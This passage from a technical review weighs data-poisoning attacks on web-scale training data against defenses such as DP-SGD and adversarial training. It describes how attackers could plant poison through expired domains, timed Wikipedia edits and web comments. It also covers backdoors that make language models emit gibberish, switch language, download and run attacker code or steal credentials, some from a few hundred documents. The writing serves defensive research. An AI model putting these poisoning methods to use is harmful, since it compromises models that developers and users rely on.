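### Getting poison into a web dataset

These experiments assume that the attacker can add poison to the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how cheaply someone could do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have since expired, and anyone who buys such a domain can put different images at those addresses. In 2023, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

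The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have useful captions. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of the dataset), they made the model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. In a second attack, they made an image generator's filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These figures come from a single trained model, but its dataset was about 4,000 times larger than the limit in Lukas and Kerschbaum's claim.

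Language-model developers use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and an attacker can predict roughly when the snapshot process will reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. The estimate ignores limits on how many edits one person can make.

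Six image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image so that users can discard any that have changed. This check also discards many images that changed for harmless reasons. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already malicious when the maintainers recorded the hashes. Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

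Language-model developers filter web pages heavily, which should stop some of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much would survive if an attacker posted it in comment sections. About 3.4% of crawled pages have comments, 72% of comments survive the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages pass the quality filters. A poisoned comment intended for a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of getting through. To place 250 of them, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 pages with comment sections. Automated posting could reach either number. But the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them may have less effect than 250 full documents.

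### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They describe a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

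The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half that amount and on twice that amount. For each setup, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

To measure success, they used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger means that the text is noticeably broken. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size, while 100 documents weren't enough:

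| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Fails | Works | Works |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Fails | Works | Works |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Fails | Works | Works |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Fails | Works | Works |

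The models in the table grew along with the datasets, so the table doesn't quite show that adding clean data fails to weaken the attack. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution of the poisoned data. The extra runs with half and twice the data separate the two effects and gave similar results, but they cover only a fourfold range.

Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. As with the first backdoor, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

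The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data much more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried. According to the curves they fitted to the results for the two models, a hundredfold increase in data raises the required number of poisoned examples by only three to five. They warn that the form of these curves is sensitive to small changes in the data.

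### Clean training after the attack

Further training on clean data weakens these backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia model for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, and the German backdoor slowly faded. In the Llama experiments, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero when training began with all the poisoned examples and continued with 100,000 clean ones. A real attacker's poisoned examples would more likely be scattered through the data, which was the arrangement where the attack worked best.

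A short round of training against the unwanted behavior worked faster. After training on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded less than 30% of the time, and similar training almost eliminated the one in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what that behavior is can't choose examples as well.

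Souly and colleagues suggest three directions for defenses: filtering the data, continued clean training, and detecting or eliciting backdoors in the finished model. They don't discuss defenses that change the training procedure itself, such as DP-SGD.

### More complex backdoors

A model can easily learn to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could plant a complex behavior, such as stealing data, in a frontier model with so few poisoned documents.

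Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing "anthropic". An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

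Even by this generous measure, 250 poisoned documents failed in all five runs. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. These single runs are too erratic to establish a threshold. Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or roughly 500,000 documents, gave clearer results. The path trigger worked 13% of the time in the small model, 52% in the medium and 93% in the large.

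So the number of documents an attacker needs may hardly depend on the size of the dataset but still vary greatly from one behavior to another. But the two studies differed in more than the behavior, because Hu and colleagues measured success after extensive clean training, while the 72 models of Souly and colleagues had none. Some of the 250-document backdoors might have existed after pretraining and then disappeared during the clean training.

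It is also unclear whether larger models keep more of the poison's effect after clean training. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company over another, and the share of the effect that survived fine-tuning fell from about 40% in their smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, using different poisons, model sizes and fine-tuning data.

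In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) confirmed in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, also for a backdoor that steals passwords and other credentials. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned conversations. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so this is weak evidence about much larger datasets.

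The pattern also doesn't hold for attacks that degrade a model's overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the harm from random corruption of the training text and found that it follows an approximate power law in the poison rate. More clean data should therefore protect against this kind of availability attack, even if it does little against backdoors.

### What differential privacy guarantees against 250 documents

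At the privacy budgets researchers normally use, Ma and colleagues' theorem guarantees almost no protection against 250 poisoned documents. With ε = 2, it guarantees only that the attacker's expected loss, which the attacker tries to minimize, will be at least e^(−500), or about 10^(−217), times its value without poisoning.

The Gaussian form of the bound is tighter, but still nowhere near enough. A budget of ε = 2 with δ = 0.00001 corresponds to μ of about 0.5. If a model trained on clean data would show the attacker's behavior 1% of the time, about five poisoned documents can raise the ceiling to 50%. To keep 250 documents at or below that ceiling, the defender needs

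250 · μ ≤ Φ⁻¹(0.5) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 2.33

so μ can be at most about 0.0093 per document. This corresponds to ε of about 0.025. The requirement is looser for behavior that a clean model would almost never show. If its probability without poisoning is one in a million, μ can be as high as 0.019.

Large datasets do make such values of μ possible. When training passes over the data once, each record enters one batch on average, and the approximation for DP-SGD becomes μ ≈ 1/(σ√T), where T is the number of steps. With σ = 2, about 3,000 steps are enough. Keeping the model accurate is harder, because the noise in the averaged gradient shrinks only if the batches grow, and larger batches mean fewer steps per pass, which raises μ again.

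These calculations treat each poisoned document as one record, but language models usually train on fixed-length sequences, and the privacy guarantee then covers one sequence. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens. If a sequence holds 1,024 tokens, a document of that length spans two or three sequences, so 250 documents affect 500 to 750 records. To be safe, the defender would need μ of about 0.003 per sequence. With the 4,096-token sequences that Hu and colleagues used, more than half of such documents would fall entirely within one sequence.

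The guarantee also depends on how the developer cuts the text. If the developer joins all the documents into one long text and cuts it every 1,024 tokens, inserting a document shifts every later cut, so the poisoned and clean datasets can differ in millions of sequences. The guarantee for two or three sequences per document holds only if the poison replaces text of the same length, or if the developer arranges the documents so that one can't shift the others.

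### Does a larger dataset help DP-SGD?

DP-SGD can stop attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. In a language-model test by Waheed and colleagues with 67,349 records, it stopped an attack that used 67 poisoned records, but an attack that used 673 succeeded about half the time. It is unclear how the number of poisoned records DP-SGD can stop in practice changes as the dataset grows. That number might stay fixed, or rise because each record has less weight in a larger dataset.

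The two hypotheses give very different predictions. For a dataset 1,000 times larger than that of Waheed and colleagues, with about 67 million records, an attack would reach the same 50% success rate at these poison counts:

| How the limit changes | Poison count (k) | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 673 | 0.001% |
| Grows with the square root of the dataset | about 21,000 | 0.03% |
| Grows in proportion to the dataset | 673,000 | 1% |

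The square root comes from the Gaussian guarantee, if batch size, noise scale and number of passes stay the same. Proportional growth is plausible if the developer increases the batch size along with the dataset and keeps the number of steps and the learning rate the same. Each clipped gradient then makes up a smaller part of each step, and no record appears more often than before.

Attacks on ordinary training need a nearly constant number of poisons, which favors a fixed limit. More clean text does little to counteract the poisons, and clipping doesn't change this. Noise could change it, since noise accumulates over a longer training run, but extra noise made little difference in the test by Waheed and colleagues. If clipping provides most of the protection, there is less reason to expect the square-root growth.

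On the other hand, Hong and colleagues found that the gradients of backdoored images stand out early in training. In ordinary training, a few poisoned examples in a huge dataset may therefore make up for their small numbers with large gradients. Clipping each example's gradient would prevent that, so the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed for an attack might not carry over to DP-SGD.

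Souly and colleagues provide indirect evidence that poisoning gets harder when each training example has less effect. They reduced that effect by cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth, and the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. That is only a 4.5-fold increase for a 16-fold cut. With clipping, the increase might be larger.

The small-data experiments also don't show whether clipping can withstand more poisons as the dataset grows. Waheed and colleagues used only one dataset size. Xu and colleagues used several, and BERT needed no tighter clipping on the largest than on a much smaller one, but they didn't look for the largest number of poisons that clipping could withstand at each size. The web-scale experiments didn't test DP-SGD either. Hu and colleagues clipped gradients, as is common in pretraining, but they clipped the gradient of the whole batch,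 whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient.

Even a fixed limit could be useful. In the test by Waheed and colleagues, without a defense, an attack needed between 6 and 67 poisoned examples to succeed half the time. DP-SGD raised that to about 673, at least a tenfold increase. If the same factor applied to pretraining, which is a guess, the gibberish backdoor would take thousands of documents instead of 250. That would still be only about 0.002% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

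## Whether the defenses can be run at large scale

Google has trained a language model with DP-SGD on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, and researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz have used adversarial training on more than a billion captioned images. Both methods can therefore run at the scale of web data. They take far more computation than ordinary training, and DP-SGD still makes models much less accurate. Neither group tested whether its model resists poisoning.

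### Why more data makes privacy cheaper

DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, and the amount doesn't depend on how many examples the batch contains. With noise scale σ, clipping norm C and L examples per batch, the noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/L in each direction. Making the batch ten times larger therefore cuts this noise to a tenth. But if the dataset stays the same size, each record also appears in ten times as many batches, which weakens the privacy guarantee. More data solves this problem, because each batch then contains a smaller share of the dataset.

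The table changes only the number of records and the batch size from the earlier run, which used 10,000 records, batches of 100, σ = 4, C = 1 and 10,000 steps. The last column gives μ from the earlier Gaussian approximation, where a smaller μ means stronger privacy.

| Records | Batch size | Noise in the averaged gradient | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 25 |
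| 1 million | 100 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |

Enlarging only the batch destroys the guarantee (second row). With 100 times as much data, the developer can divide the noise by 100 at the same μ, divide μ by 100 at the same noise, or divide both by 10. The training run in the last row also takes 100 times as much computation as the one in the first.

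Developers have mostly used additional data to improve accuracy and kept ε at a conventional value such as 2 or 8. This makes private training more practical but doesn't help much against poisoning, because the number of poisoned records the guarantee covers depends on μ. If μ stays the same while the dataset grows 100-fold, the fraction of poisoned records the guarantee covers falls 100-fold.

### Private training on ImageNet

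In 2022, image classifiers trained privately from scratch on large datasets were still very inaccurate. The best earlier ImageNet result was 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 32.4% at ε = 8, using 1.27 million training images and batches of 16,384. A similar network trained without privacy reaches about 76%.

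The method was developed on CIFAR-10, where a series of changes raised accuracy at ε = 8 from 50.8% to 79.7%. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 added about four points. Computing gradients for 16 altered copies of each image and averaging them before clipping added another seven. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the clipping norm still limits each image's total contribution, but it takes much more computation.

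Pretraining helped far more. De and colleagues took a network trained without privacy on four billion other labeled images, then fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet. It reached 83.8% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% when they fine-tuned it without privacy. As with any private fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining images.

De and colleagues acknowledge that their reported privacy budgets also leave out the privacy loss from trying many settings on the same data. They checked for privacy leaks with attacks meant to reveal whether an image was in the training set, but they did not test poisoning.

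### Scaling laws for private language models

Until 2025, the largest privately trained models had hundreds of millions of parameters. To find out what larger private models would need, McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters (*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, 2025). They trained each size at 18 noise levels, always with batches of 1,024 sequences, and predicted the results for other batch sizes by assuming that the loss depends mainly on the noise in the averaged gradient.

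For a given computing budget, private training worked best with a much smaller model and much more text per parameter than ordinary training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 10 billion parameters for an ordinary model but only about 100 million for a private one. The usual rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, while private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000.

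Additional computation also stops helping at some point. With 100 million records and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations, which is enough for a model of 114 million parameters. The Gaussian approximation shows why. For T steps, N records and C = 1, keeping μ fixed requires noise in the averaged gradient of

√T / (N · μ)

The batch size has dropped out of this formula. Once batches are large, making them larger still forces the developer to raise σ in proportion, and the benefit disappears. Only more records or a looser guarantee reduces the noise further. (Small batches do worse than the formula suggests, because they would need a σ far below 1, where the approximation fails and the true privacy loss rises steeply.)

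For a private model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggested collecting data from a billion people, accepting an ε of about 10 and using about 10²³ operations. By comparison, they cited an estimate that ordinary training could support a model of about 20 billion parameters with two billion examples. They studied only the loss on ordinary text and did not test poisoning.

### VaultGemma

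Google released a private language model with one billion parameters in September 2025. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an ordinary Gemma 2 model. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch. The final loss was within 1% of what an improved version of the scaling laws predicted.

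The dataset contains about 12.7 billion sequences, so each one entered a batch about four times on average. The noise in the averaged gradient was about 0.0000012 times the clipping norm, compared with 0.04 in the small example. Noise of this size still matters because it affects the gradient for each of VaultGemma's billion parameters, and it adds up.

Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages:

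| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
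| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that privately trained models are now about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because VaultGemma also uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks odd too, because it is higher than Gemma 3's.

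The largest gap is on TriviaQA, as one would expect if private training mainly prevents a model from learning facts that appear in few sequences. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related drawback.

The guarantee is per sequence, so a long document counts as several records. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. An attacker who gets one document into a heavily sampled source could therefore affect many records.

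VaultGemma still seems to be the largest language model trained privately from scratch. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first such model with a billion parameters. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as the proof that private training works at production scale. Google did not report testing it for poisoning.

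### What a memorization test can show

Google tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training data. It took about a million samples from the dataset, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It counted both exact matches and near-matches that differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison produced some.

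This is good evidence that clipping and noise limit the influence of single records even in a very large run. It is much weaker evidence that they limit poisoning, in which many records teach the model the same behavior. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model, that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence but can generally supply one that appears in many. A trigger and its response, repeated across hundreds of documents, are more like the second kind of fact.

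By a rough calculation with VaultGemma's settings, one sequence can push the model in a chosen direction over the whole run by at most about 2% of the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Together, 500 sequences pushing the same way, or 250 documents of about two sequences each, can move it by about ten times that standard deviation. This is a worst case, like the earlier estimate for film reviews, but it shows how a model could pass the memorization test and still learn a backdoor from 250 documents.

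The test would probably miss such a backdoor. A random sample of a million sequences would contain, on average, only 0.04 of the 500 poisoned ones. Even if the sample did include one, the test might not detect the backdoor. In the gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues, for example, the model doesn't have to reproduce the random tokens from any training document. To test for poisoning, researchers would instead plant the poisoned documents before training and compare the model's behavior with and without the trigger.

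### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training reached ImageNet earlier than private training did. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet models that resisted single-step attacks when most work on adversarial training still used small problems. Stronger attacks take several steps, and generating them with three steps during training multiplies the computation by about four. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

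Adversarial training used to greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues quote a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50, a standard image network. They don't give the perturbation radius for that result, so it can't be compared directly with later ones. By 2023, a larger network had reached 78.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 59.6% under strong attacks with a radius of 4/255.

### Adversarial training on web images

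Wang, Li and colleagues then used a method called AdvXL to train on far larger datasets. To save computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with only one or two inner steps. A much shorter final stage used full-size images and three steps. In a test on ImageNet with a smaller network, one inner step in the first stage led to the same final robustness as three, with half the computation. They estimate that training their largest model at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

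That model has a billion parameters and was trained mainly on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. It processed 5.12 billion images in the first stage, counting repeats. Its ImageNet accuracy was 83.9% on unaltered images and 71.0% under attack at a radius of 4/255. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* later reached 71.5% under attack using artificial images.

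Larger datasets helped even without longer training. When the researchers replaced ImageNet's 1.3 million images with a related set of 13 million and kept the number of images processed during training the same, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on unaltered images and 1.4 points under attack. The largest model had high accuracy, but they didn't train it on the same data without adversarial training, so they couldn't measure how much the defense reduced its accuracy.

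In *Double Visual Defense*, a 2025 successor, Wang, Xie and colleagues applied adversarial training to a CLIP-type model. They trained it from scratch on DataComp-1B in about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. They say that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary CLIP training. Their model, ΔCLIP, was 74.8% accurate on ImageNet without training on its labels, close to the 76.6% of OpenAI's best CLIP model. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 60.0%, while that of OpenAI's model fell to zero.

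The small difference in ordinary accuracy may understate how much the defense reduces accuracy, because ΔCLIP is larger than OpenAI's model and was trained on more data. ΔCLIP also did much worse on some other tests. On satellite photographs, for example, its accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's model.

Neither project tested poisoning, and their results provide little evidence about it. Both mostly used a radius of 4/255, which is far too small to counter a conspicuous patch. Adversarial training could even strengthen a patch backdoor, as Weng and colleagues found on ImageNet, although their finding may not apply here because the models in these two projects learn from captions rather than fixed classes.

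False captions, like those in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, would be another problem, because adversarial training would spread the mistake to similar versions of the image, as it does with wrong labels.

### The cost for a developer

The case for private training at scale has strengthened since 2022. Researchers can now predict the loss of a large private run before starting it, and the software is freely available. Some technical obstacles have also proved minor. For example, DP-SGD's random sampling produces batches of different sizes, which are awkward for AI chips. Google padded or trimmed them to a fixed size, and the padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

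The extra computation is much harder to avoid. VaultGemma was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter and token, that took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. A developer choosing between private and ordinary training would have to compare VaultGemma with a model of that size, so private training sacrifices much more performance than the gap with Gemma 3 1B suggests.

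A guarantee that covered 250 poisoned documents would need an ε of about 0.025, whereas VaultGemma's is 2. For a given amount of noise in the averaged gradient, reducing μ tenfold requires about ten times as many records, and VaultGemma already used 13 trillion tokens. A developer would therefore have to accept much more noise and a less accurate model.

Adversarial training looks more practical at large scale than differentially private training, since its large runs kept high accuracy. But those runs used the standard version, which defends against small changes to images. Training on simulated poisons is better suited to targeted poisoning, but on CIFAR-10 it took 16 times as long as ordinary training. Nobody appears to have tried it on web-scale data.

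For now, DP-SGD is more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and the model already has most of its abilities. Sinha's talk was mainly about protecting companies' own fine-tuning data, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* applies the same approach to a code-completion model. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD could help a company that trusts its base model but worries about poisoned records from customers or contractors.
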